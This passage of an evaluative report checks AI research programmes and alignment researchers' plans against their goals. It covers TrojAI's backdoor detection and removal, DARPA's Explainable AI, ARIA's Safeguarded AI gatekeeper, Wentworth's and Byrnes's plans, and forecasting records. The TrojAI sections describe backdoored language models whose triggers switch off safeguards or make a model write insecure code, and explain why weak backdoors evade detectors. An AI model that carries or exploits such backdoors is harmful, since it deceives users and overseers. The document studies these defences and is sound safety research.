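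The testers switched for a good reason, to compare detectors without penalising poor calibration. But a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank it against. Suppose a detector gives every poisoned model 30% and every clean model 20%. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but a buyer who rejects only models above 50% will accept all the poisoned ones. The change therefore made the scores a worse guide to whether TrojAI had produced the trustworthy probability for each model that the call asked for.

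In their conclusion, Reese and colleagues write that the programme achieved its "core objectives", but they don't compare these scores with a numerical target there. Readers therefore have to decide for themselves whether an AUC of 0.75 on object detectors counts as success.

### Large language models

The final report's summary describes large language models, the kind behind modern chatbots, as an unsolved security problem that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. There are too many possible sentences to search for triggers, and an attacker can use an abstract topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

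The test results are more mixed. In the first round with these models, in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams all had an AUC of 1. This is unlikely to be luck, because if half of the 12 test models were poisoned, a detector that guessed would have only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking every poisoned model above every clean one. But with so few models, even a detector that caught all six poisoned ones might have a true detection rate as low as 54%.

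The testers had also unintentionally made detection easier. They accepted a poisoned language model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time, though an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a trigger that reliable. When they tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the AUC varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing.

The same weakness did not appear in an earlier round with smaller models that answer questions about a text, where less reliable backdoors lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Together, the results suggest that the methods found strong backdoors in a few language models but could not be relied on to find weaker backdoors.

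Researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on these models' internal activity to detect when a backdoor was active. The probes' median AUC was 0.99, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers trained the probes with known triggers, which somebody inspecting a suspicious model would not have. Anthropic's experiments with planted faults had the same limitation when its researchers already knew which words to count.

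### Removing a backdoor

When IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, it added the goal of removing backdoors from models while keeping them useful. Large models are expensive, so buyers would rather repair one than throw it away.

The testers scored repairs with a measure they called fidelity. For language models it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}}$$

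Here *A* is how often the trigger works and *M* is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A perfect repair has a fidelity of 1, and one that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and the test score from 60% to 54% has a fidelity of 0.54.

In a December 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, the best fidelity for language models was 0.52. Third place, with 0.45, went to an entry under the name of the example code NIST provides to help teams get started.

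Even the best method's score of 0.52 may overstate how well it works. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so random guessing gets about 25% right. If a model originally got 60%, a "repair" that left it guessing every answer and ignoring the trigger would still score about 0.42. Two of the seven entries in the snapshot left their models at roughly the level of guessing.

Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor "an unsolved scientific problem", because the methods can weaken it but nobody can be certain that it is gone. They recommend that organisations check where a model came from, test it before use and keep watching it afterwards, rather than rely on a single scan or repair.

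### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and had a goal that is harder to measure. It aimed to produce AI systems whose explanations would help people such as intelligence analysts and drone operators decide when to trust the systems. Eleven teams built them, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

According to Gunning and Aha, evaluators planned to test users' understanding, performance and trust, and to ask them whether an explanation was clear and useful. Each experiment would compare a system that gave full explanations with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with an ordinary AI system.

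DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* scheduled the first full evaluations for November 2018, and Gunning and Aha confirm that they took place that autumn. The software library that DARPA promised for the end of the programme is now public as XAITK.

For the second phase, DARPA originally wanted teams to test their systems on one of two common problems set by the evaluator, but the managers decided that they would learn more by letting teams work in many different areas. That was reasonable for exploring a new field, but it prevented the direct comparisons between teams that TrojAI's testers could make. The evaluator instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study, but these scores did not measure whether the explanations worked.

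The psychology team also did not fully meet its brief. DARPA had asked it to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. In 2021 the managers conceded that this had been too ambitious. The team instead produced a descriptive model, which helped the other teams plan their experiments.

The user studies were the programme's largest body of evidence, with about 12,700 participants. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises the main findings. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and they could worsen performance if they took too much effort to understand.

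These findings are useful because they show when an explanation helps. However, about 85% of participants took part unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks, and most were probably not the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind.

In one study that did use specialists, a team showed radiologists examples chosen to explain how an AI system diagnosed collapsed lungs. The radiologists became better at predicting the system's answer than at diagnosing the condition. The examples helped them understand the AI, which was one of DARPA's aims, but that doesn't mean they made better decisions with it.

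The programme found some exceptions to DARPA's assumption that the most accurate AI methods would be the hardest to explain. In Turek's example, a method first developed for explanation checked whether an image classifier was using the right evidence. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and by 1.4 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft. The gains are small, but they suggest that explanations don't always reduce accuracy.

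The two programmes also worked together. A DARPA team built a tool that helps a person examine a suspicious image classifier and test possible triggers. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated systems alone. TrojAI's rules required each detector to run without human help, which made the tests fair and repeatable but excluded the DARPA team's approach.

### How the goals turned out

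These are the verdicts in December 2026.

| Programme | Goal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Run full evaluations in November 2018 | Met | They took place that autumn |
| Explainable AI | Test systems on common problems | Retired | Teams chose their own problems instead |
| Explainable AI | Build and validate a computational model of explanation | Missed | The team produced only a descriptive model |
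| Explainable AI | Deliver a software toolkit | Met | The toolkit is public |
| TrojAI | Deliver software that estimates whether a model has a backdoor | Met | Teams delivered working detectors, though their accuracy varied |
| TrojAI | Remove backdoors without much loss of ability (added in 2022) | Partly met | Methods reduce the danger but can't guarantee removal |

Deliverable goals did better than outcome goals, as on Anthropic's roadmap. TrojAI's detection goal counts as met only because the goal was to deliver software. It would count as missed if the goal had been to detect backdoors reliably in any kind of model.

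TrojAI's original two-year plan was for detecting trojans. IARPA used the extension to cover more kinds of model and to start work on removing trojans, so the extension should not count as a delay. The final report was slow, though. It is dated 23 January 2026, more than a year after the last set of test models, which dates from December 2024.

### Whether AI overtook the programmes

TrojAI's planners expected to start with classifiers for small images and move on to recurrent networks, which were then commonly used for audio and text. Google had already released BERT, an influential language model, in October 2018. BERT used a newer design called the transformer, which later came to dominate language processing and made today's chatbots possible.

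The researchers could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The first test round with such models was in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release. Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 test models (1%) were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. In 2019 the worry was a misread road sign, but by the end of the programme an attacker could use a trigger to switch off a chatbot's safeguards or make it write insecure code.

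Plenty of products still use image classifiers, the kind of system TrojAI was designed for. IARPA planned the work in stages, so the testers could add new kinds of model as they appeared. They never added audio models, which the call had mentioned as a possibility, but they would have learned nothing about language models from a single test fixed in 2019.

The Explainable AI programme finished in 2021, before the shift to large language models was so obvious. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, but the DARPA teams worked mostly on image analysis and simulated agents. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, the programme's managers thought the talk of an AI catastrophe common in 2015 had faded into a distant curiosity. The programme's findings about when people benefit from explanations have probably aged better than its software, because they depend less on the type of model.

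Two programmes are too few to establish a general rule, although AI progress also overtook ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain. The risk arises because an agency has to define the problem using the AI systems of the time, and needs a year or more to write a call and choose the teams. If the programme then runs for four years, its final results address a problem defined at least five years earlier.

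### Whether "unsolved" is a proper result

A research agency could argue that its purpose is to find out what is possible, and that its goals are too easy if every programme meets them. On this view, TrojAI served its purpose by showing that nobody could yet guarantee the removal of a backdoor, and that detectors with perfect scores could fail on slightly different models.

This is a good defence of the programme. Several well-funded teams worked on the problem for years and had every reason to succeed, and NIST tested them on models they had not seen. Their failure is much stronger evidence that the problem is hard than a company's statement that its own research had been harder than expected. Buyers who know that a scan may miss a weak backdoor also have more reason to insist on knowing who trained the model and on what data.

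These teams had not solved the problem by the end of 2024, but that doesn't show it can't be solved. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work, and they point out that the theory of why some backdoors are harder to find is far from complete.

The defence also doesn't change whether the goal was met. IARPA wanted to remove backdoors, and a well-run attempt doesn't make an organisation that needs a clean model any safer. A scorer should record "partly met" and note separately that the programme produced reliable evidence about what remains unsolved. If an agency wants a negative answer to count as success, it can word the goal as a question, such as whether any method can remove a backdoor from a language model without harming it, and say in advance which test would answer that question.

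## A British programme overtaken by AI progress

IARPA kept TrojAI current by updating its tests. ARIA made a much bigger change to Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, less than halfway through the programme, it cancelled its largest grant before choosing a recipient. Six months later, it published new goals.

### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testing cannot show an AI system to be safe, because testers can try only a finite number of prompts. He wanted a guarantee that also covered conditions nobody had tested. An AI "gatekeeper" would provide it. For an electricity grid, the process might go like this:

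1. Engineers and AI assistants build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write a safety specification, such as the highest acceptable probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. If the proof is valid, the operator can use the controller.

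The proof has to establish that

$$P(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in I$$

Here *I* is the set of starting conditions the model allows, and *p* is the accepted risk. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The proof covers only what is in the model. If the engineers overlook a way for the grid to fail, the controller can pass the check and still cause a blackout, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models.

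The £59 million budget was meant to last four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas (TAs), each meant to disprove an objection. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, ARIA's funding calls offered about £54 million of the total, including £14.2 million for software and interfaces in a February 2025 call and £3.4 million for social questions.

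| Area | Task | Objection | Funding offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Build a modelling language, a proof checker and interfaces | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | £21.1m |
| TA2, machine learning | Train AI to build models, find proofs and produce controllers | AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | £19m |
| TA3, applications | Use the method in real industries | Nobody would adopt it | £13.8m |

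Dalrymple wanted the programme to produce, by its end, a system that beat existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's August 2024 call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI*, added a stretch goal of having an operator use such a system in practice by 2028.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase

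ARIA's June 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to one British non-profit organisation to do all the main machine-learning research from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Other teams depended on this organisation, which was to approve the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027.

ARIA had offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing bids. In its April 2025 call for those teams, it warned that it might not award the main grant to anyone. It had also loosened its definition of a proof to allow methods whose guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit. Such a method may estimate a risk well, but it doesn't guarantee a firm upper bound on that risk with the computing power people actually have.

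Bids closed on 1 October. On 28 November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why ARIA had stopped the selection. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, as METR's time-horizon measurements also showed. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's help. When he told colleagues that they would probably select nobody, the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

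Weak bids could have led to the same result. In 2024 Dalrymple called it an open question whether ARIA could attract strong enough people to Britain for this work, and the rules barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly. He did not discuss the quality of the bids in the interview, so it is hard to tell how much that mattered.

Some evidence already supported his prediction. On a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA (2026) cites in a later funding call, off-the-shelf language models wrote software with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. But proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable is a different problem, so success on software is only weak evidence that general models will solve it.

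### Why agreement on gatekeepers mattered

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced him as director. Ammann adds in the second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

In his original game theory, Dalrymple imagined two rivals, each choosing whether to use advanced AI only behind a gatekeeper. He scored an accident as 0 and winning the race with unrestricted AI, without an accident, as 1. In his main example, gatekept AI would provide about 17% of the value of unrestricted AI for ten years, but would reduce the chance of an accident from 50% to 0.6%.

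| A player's choice | If the rival uses gatekeepers | If the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Use gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Do not use them | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player should do whatever it expects the other to do. With these assumed numbers, a player does better with gatekeepers only if it is more than 57% sure that the rival will use them too. The 57% is not a real estimate, but the example shows that a working gatekeeper might change little if neither side trusted the other to adopt it.

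Ammann supports the first reason for the change with links to measurements of AI progress, but offers no comparable evidence for the second. Her new aim is to make society more resilient to advanced AI, for example by using AI to write software that attackers cannot break into. A company or a power station can benefit from this without waiting for an international agreement.

### The second cancellation

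ARIA also cancelled part of the second phase of the applications work. In the first half of 2026 it announced on the programme's web page that it would not go ahead with the planned call for work on physical systems such as power grids. It had expected to spend about £8 million on two to four teams. The first-phase projects would continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extending a few of them.

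ARIA had planned to show that people could benefit from powerful AI without direct access to it, but now considered this plan outdated because AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If dangerous models are widely available, a gatekeeper around one model does not stop people from misusing the others.

By December 2026 ARIA described the machine-learning area as "cancelled" and the applications area as "repurposed". "Repurposed" is accurate for the applications area as a whole, but a reader could easily miss that ARIA had dropped the planned funding call for physical systems.

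### The two theses compared

| Part of the plan | First thesis | Second thesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling and proof tools | TA1, mainly for physical systems | TA1, also for software, hardware and scientific models | Kept and widened |
| Public deliberation about acceptable risk | TA2.4 | TA1.4 | Renumbered |
| Machine learning | Rest of TA2 | None | Dropped |
| Applications | TA3, physical systems | TA2, starting with cybersecurity | Renumbered and widened |
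| Success | Beat existing operations in at least one field | "Credible proof points" and the tools behind them | Loosened |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement on gatekeepers | A more resilient society | Replaced |

ARIA had moved public deliberation to TA1 by February 2025, so the pivot did not cause every change in numbering. The new thesis still calls for mathematical guarantees and open-source tools, and the programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027.

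The second thesis kept the economic target at a similar level, although its figure looks smaller. It looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, while the first promised a demonstration in a field worth billions. But Dalrymple's selection criteria also mentioned hundreds of millions a year, and at the 5.33% discount rate he used, a permanent benefit of £200 million a year is worth about £3.8 billion today.

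The change in applications is more important. In August 2024 ARIA set verified software aside because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change people's minds about what could be done. In 2026 it chose verified software as its first target. Ammann justifies this choice by saying that the earlier successes were too slow and expensive to repeat widely. For example, it took about 27 person-years to prove the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system kernel correct. Doing such work cheaply at scale would be a real advance.

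But software is a narrower test of the original idea. ARIA pointed out in 2024 that verified software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, without a separate model of the world. A provably secure firewall would therefore provide little evidence about whether engineers can model a power grid well enough to trust a proof about it.

The published budgets are also hard to reconcile. The calls that remained after the changes had offered £27.5 million. Adding the £18 million that Ammann says went to tools and the £20 million that ARIA now offers for cybersecurity gives £65.5 million, but the programme's total is still £59 million. ARIA may have spent less than it offered on some calls, or counted part of the £18 million twice.

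### Which original aims can still be scored

The dates come from the June 2025 call, except for the demonstration, which was due by the end of the programme.

| Original aim | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a machine-learning team | By December 2025 | Retired |
| Have that team approve the requirements for the tools | May 2026 | Retired |
| Choose two to four areas for full products | July 2026 | Retired |
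| Deliver a full specification of the modelling and proof language | September 2026 | Untestable until ARIA reports the result |
| Finish building the tools | August or September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete the machine-learning research | End of 2027 | Retired |
| Deliver products or real pilots for the chosen areas | End of 2027 | Retired |
| Beat existing operations in at least one field | End of 2027 | Restated; original not yet due |

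ARIA could still achieve the last aim. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is testing its ideas with industrial partners. If a system from this team or another in the programme beats existing operations on performance and robustness, with a valid safety guarantee, ARIA will have met Dalrymple's original goal.

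### Good management or a shifted target

ARIA had strong reasons to cancel the machine-learning grant. The grant would have paid a new organisation £18 million to develop skills that general models might soon have anyway, and continuing only to preserve a clean record would have been a poor use of public money. ARIA had spent at most £1 million on preparatory grants, though applicants had also had to write proposals of 30 to 50 pages and secure at least £3.6 million in conditional outside funding. The agency explained its decision publicly and kept the first thesis online.

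The same argument does not justify dropping the physical applications. If general models were learning the skills faster than expected, a demonstration on a power grid should have become easier. ARIA had other reasons for preferring cybersecurity, including the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback from software. These may be good reasons to pursue a different goal, but they do not show that the original one was obsolete.

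The new definition of success also makes failure harder to detect. Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after the programme ends. She may be right, since people often find the main uses for useful tools later, but nobody can judge that in 2027. The first decision therefore looks like good management, while the second at least partly moved the target.

### The evidence to look for at the end of 2027

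ARIA could test Dalrymple's prediction. It asked the first application teams to create test problems of increasing difficulty, which it planned to use as benchmarks for the whole programme. If the best general AI systems of late 2027 can build the required models, find valid proofs and train safe controllers for these problems, he was right that a specialised team was unnecessary. Applicants for the £18 million grant also had to forecast how far general AI progress would improve their results. If ARIA published these forecasts without the applicants' names, they would show whether his view was reasonable at the time.

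The cybersecurity projects need a different test. ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, and an independent "red team" to attack it. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, with six weeks of building, one of attacks, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA has to approve each target, but the blue teams help choose what they are tested on, unlike TrojAI's researchers. A team that fails on a hard target could therefore choose an easier one and present only the later success. None of ARIA's nine criteria for judging the projects has a numerical pass mark.

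The original schedule also leaves little time, with room for at most eight sprints between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. On 3 December ARIA had not yet announced the successful teams, although some may already have started. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, applicants in the next round were due to hear on 30 November. A team from that round that started in early January would have time for five full sprints.

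ARIA already requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. It should also publish each target before the sprint begins, and the red team's report afterwards, even if the system failed. At the end of 2027, outsiders could then check how many of the first targets the teams had met and whether anyone was using the software.

If general models solve the original test problems and somebody completes a physical demonstration, it will be hard to dispute that ARIA managed the programme well. If the models solve the problems but nobody has used them on a physical system, ARIA will have been right to save the £18 million but will have missed its original goal. If the models fail, ARIA will have cancelled research that was still necessary for the original goal, even if the cybersecurity teams do well.

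## Researchers' yearly plans and forecasts checked against results

ARIA explained its change of plan partly because it was spending public money. Researchers who work alone seldom have to explain such changes, but a few publish an explanation every December, along with their next plan.

Finished papers report what worked and usually leave out failed attempts, months spent on other things, and why the author stopped believing in an earlier approach. In *Intellectual progress in 2022*, Beren (2023) describes the year he left academia and became head of research at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. He thought he had learned a fair amount, especially about how businesses and investing work in practice, but he had less to show for it in papers, so the year would have looked poor judged by his publications alone.

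### Wentworth's plan

The longest series of this kind began in December 2021, when the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Plan*. He wanted first to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals, and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values. He gave this a better than 50% chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrived. His median estimate was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

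Most of Wentworth's work is about abstraction. The many molecules in a gas collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion soon grows until almost nothing about the individual molecules helps predict what the gas will do. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, so a human, an alien and an AI should all describe the gas in these terms. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. If "tree" and "human" are also natural abstractions, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI and eventually use those concepts to give it a good goal.

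The first result he was waiting for was a set of efficient algorithms that could extract these abstractions from a simulation or a trained model. He compared them to the thermometer, which let people study heat by measuring it. He hoped to have them ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to interpretability while he moved on. He also expected alignment to have a workable paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and tools, within about five years, though he was less sure that other researchers would adopt it.

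A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and another researcher had each tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and failed. A more limited attempt on an image model had worked "quite well". He had also spent less time on research than he expected, because he accepted almost every conference or workshop invitation in the first half of the year and spent much of the second half training newcomers.

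He was still slightly more optimistic than before. Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and putting it into practice only mildly slower, though he admitted that this pattern can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality. He also said he had expected the plan to take eight years, about three for the theory and five to make it work in practice, and judged that he was on schedule or a little ahead. But nobody else had seen that estimate, and he had missed the deadline for the set of algorithms, the only dated result he had published in advance.

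Wentworth also wrote in the 2022 review that he had largely ignored corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, because he doubted it was coherent. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, persuaded him to re-examine the old results against it, and he found them weak. He changed his aim to finding out which goals an AI could naturally express in its own concepts before choosing one. His daily work stayed the same because he thought every candidate goal depended on understanding abstraction.

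*The Plan* (2023) reported its main progress in a piece of mathematics called natural latents. Roughly, a summary of a system is a natural latent if you can work it out from many different parts of the system and it accounts for everything those parts tell you about one another. The temperature of a gas in a box comes close, because a thermometer gives about the same reading in any corner, and once you know the temperature, one corner tells you little more about another. Unlike Wentworth's earlier mathematics, natural latents worked for finite systems and for summaries that are only approximately right.

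By then he was hoping for a bigger result, though he gave no date for it. He wanted a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained system will tend to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Interpretability researchers would then know which parts of a model to treat as its concepts.

### The same result, graded twice

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor from natural latents. They chose the quickest and crudest route at every step, expecting to learn something even if the editor failed. The editor did not work very well, and they learned little. In *The Plan* (2024), Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

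A reader asked how this fitted with the image experiment that had worked "quite well" two years earlier. Wentworth replied that the earlier experiment had used a very small network and that the degree of success had been about the same both times, but he had raised his standard. In 2022 he was content if the method moved anything in the picture in a natural way, and by 2024 he wanted it to move one person's head. The higher standard was sensible for a product, but if he had written down a criterion for success in 2022, he could not so easily have counted two similar results first as a success and then as a failure.

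By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that alignment would soon become a field with agreed questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. He thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive as he was alone.

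The latest review appeared on 31 December 2025. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes natural latents as a first foothold on the problem and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next one but don't know what it will look like. He gives no new odds or date.

| Expectation | Stated | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for extracting abstractions ready in the first half of 2022 | 2021 | 2022: did not happen |
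| Better than 50% chance of success before AGI | 2021 | 2022: slightly more optimistic; 2024: below 50%; 2025: no figure |
| A workable paradigm for alignment by about the end of 2026 | 2021 | 2022: forming somewhat faster than expected; 2024: hope for the field largely abandoned |
| Eight years for the whole plan, about three of them for theory | Privately in 2021, publicly in 2022 | 2022: on schedule or slightly ahead; 2024: three to four times more productivity needed |
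| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years | 2022 | 2024: not scored, but he thought the field was studying the wrong kind of model |
| AGI in 10 to 15 years | 2021 | 2022: 9 to 14 years; 2024: about 10 years, or 2 to 3 if the newest models could learn to improve themselves |

On this record, the plan is well behind schedule. The three years of theory would have ended in late 2024, even if he never expected theory and practice to be completely separate, and a year later he was looking for a basic new idea. He also forecast a paradigm within five years, and that deadline is this month. He dropped the part of the forecast about the wider field in 2024, and his search for a new idea suggests that he does not yet have a workable paradigm of his own.

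Wentworth could reply that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. He also sees the plan as one likely route among many, not as a schedule, and picks problems that would need solving on most of those routes. This is a good way to choose research topics when the route is unclear, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because work on abstraction stays worthwhile by this standard however long it takes.

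One reader commented on the 2025 review that he did not seem to be making much progress given how close he believed he was. Another thought he had come to understand some toy cases a bit better and was mistaking this for the beginning of a complete theory. Both still rated him highly as an alignment thinker.

In 2021 and again in 2023, Wentworth wrote in the series that he would change strategy substantially only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away, and would then build the best solution he could from whatever he understood. If the shorter of his two 2024 timelines is right, that point came by June 2026. He considered the longer one more likely, and in December 2025 he still planned to work on foundations until very late. He has not said what evidence would show that the 18 to 24 months had begun, so it may be hard to tell in time.

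### Byrnes's year in the mud

Steven Byrnes studies how to align an AI that learns much as a human brain does. He believes that somebody will eventually build one and that it will be far more dangerous than today's language models. Its developers will have to write a reward function, the part of the program that determines which goals the AI learns. Nobody knows what that function should be, and Byrnes hopes to have an answer before the developers need it.

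In November 2024, according to *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes published a sketch of how human social instincts might work, the result of several years' work on drives such as compassion and the wish to follow norms. A month later, in *My AGI safety research* (2024), he wrote that he would most likely begin 2025 with some bigger-picture thinking about safe AGI and eventually return to social instincts.

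By December 2025 he remembered the plan as more definite. He wrote that he had intended to apply his neuroscience to the technical alignment problem and had done so. The two versions are compatible, but the later one better describes the year he had. Readers can see the difference only because the original is still online.

He did broadly follow the plan, in either version. Whether he got the results he wanted is a different matter.

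| Work in 2025 | Did he do it? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger-picture thinking about AGI | Mostly | Two long essays; he abandoned a third, on a world with several competing AIs |
| Designing reward functions | Yes | A set of concepts he now finds indispensable, but no design he trusts |
| Human social instincts | Yes, though it was no longer his main work | A more detailed account of one proposed circuit; he still does not know what an AI with such instincts would do |
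| Keeping an AI's goals stable as it learns new concepts | Yes | Some progress, but he remains "quite confused" and doubts part of what he wrote |

Byrnes has considered two general solutions since at least 2022. One is to plant good desires in an AI and hope that they survive as it learns. The other is to give it something like human social instincts. After a year of work, he thought both had severe and possibly unsolvable problems, and he had no better idea. He described his research as moving quickly in 2024, but compared it in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud.

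His explanation is that the questions were different. A neuroscientist with a puzzle can draw on many existing experiments, and related topics are usually already understood. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so there is nothing to experiment on. A forecast for 2025 based on his 2024 pace would have been far too optimistic, even though the researcher, subject and funding were the same.

To keep his spirits up, Byrnes listed what he had learned over the previous year, and the list became quite long. It is evidence that he learned something, but it can't show whether he is closer to a solution, because discovering that two approaches may both fail would also lengthen it.

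His plan for 2026 is to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either. Almost any year of serious work would satisfy this. The two next steps he names are more useful for scoring the plan. He intends to work out what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts, and to resolve his confusion about goals that have to survive learning.

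### A research institute that called its own project a failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In 2017 it began new research directions alongside its older mathematical work. It described them publicly in late 2018, while hiring engineers to work on them, and announced that it would keep its results private by default because some might help people build dangerous AI faster.

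In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to make it the institute's main effort, and were considering other strategies. MIRI had never published a date or a test for the project, so the verdict is "retired". The leaders' judgement is still fairly convincing, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain from announcing such a failure. But most of the work was private, so outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or the team had just been slow to develop them.

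When Wentworth published his plan a year later, he asked why his research on the theory of agents should go faster than earlier work, which had been slow, especially at MIRI. He answered that MIRI had been asking not quite the right questions. It had studied how to design an AI with particular guarantees, whereas he wanted a theory that would also cover bacteria, markets and cats, so he could test his ideas on systems that already exist. This was a real difference, but his work also ran late, so MIRI's experience was probably a better guide to his timetable than he thought.

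### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Numerical forecasts leave less room than written reviews for an author to decide afterwards what counts as progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Three tests measured ability, and the fourth measured adversarial robustness, or how often an image classifier gives the right answer after an attacker has slightly altered the picture to fool it.

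The contest is old now, but few forecasts from that period put a safety property beside capabilities. These were the results for June 2022.

| Test | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
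| Robustness to altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters underestimated all three abilities and overestimated robustness. The mathematics score was about what they had expected for 2025. The language models' mathematics and exam scores both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters were 90% sure of. If those ranges had been right and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5%. The questions were not really independent, since better language models raise both the mathematics and exam scores.

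These errors compound for someone planning safety work, because a capability that arrives earlier than forecast and a safeguard that arrives later both reduce the safety margin. However, one robustness test over ten months is weak evidence that safety properties generally improve more slowly than people expect. The error was under four points, and the contest covered only one kind of attack on small images.

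The mathematics result also depended heavily on the closing date. It came from Google's Minerva, announced at the end of June 2022. If the forecast had closed a month earlier, when the best published score was still around 7%, it would have looked too optimistic. Even a forecaster who understood the trend perfectly could have missed by a wide margin because of when Google published.

The closest recent equivalent is the AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions for 2025. This time progress was slower than predicted, at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. Planners therefore can't correct for the mistakes of 2021 by assuming that AI will always beat the forecast. The grading also didn't include a measured safety property like Steinhardt's robustness score.

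### Predictions about grants

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of AI safety research, asked its staff to make numerical predictions when they recommended a grant. A typical prediction might give a 70% chance that the recipient would reach a certain milestone within a year, so someone other than the grantee was forecasting whether a dated goal would be met. The grants covered all the foundation's causes, not just AI.

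The foundation published its results in 2022, after scoring more than 700 predictions. They were reasonably well calibrated, which means events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But their Brier score was about 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

Those two findings fit together. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *p* is right, then the expected squared error is

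$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

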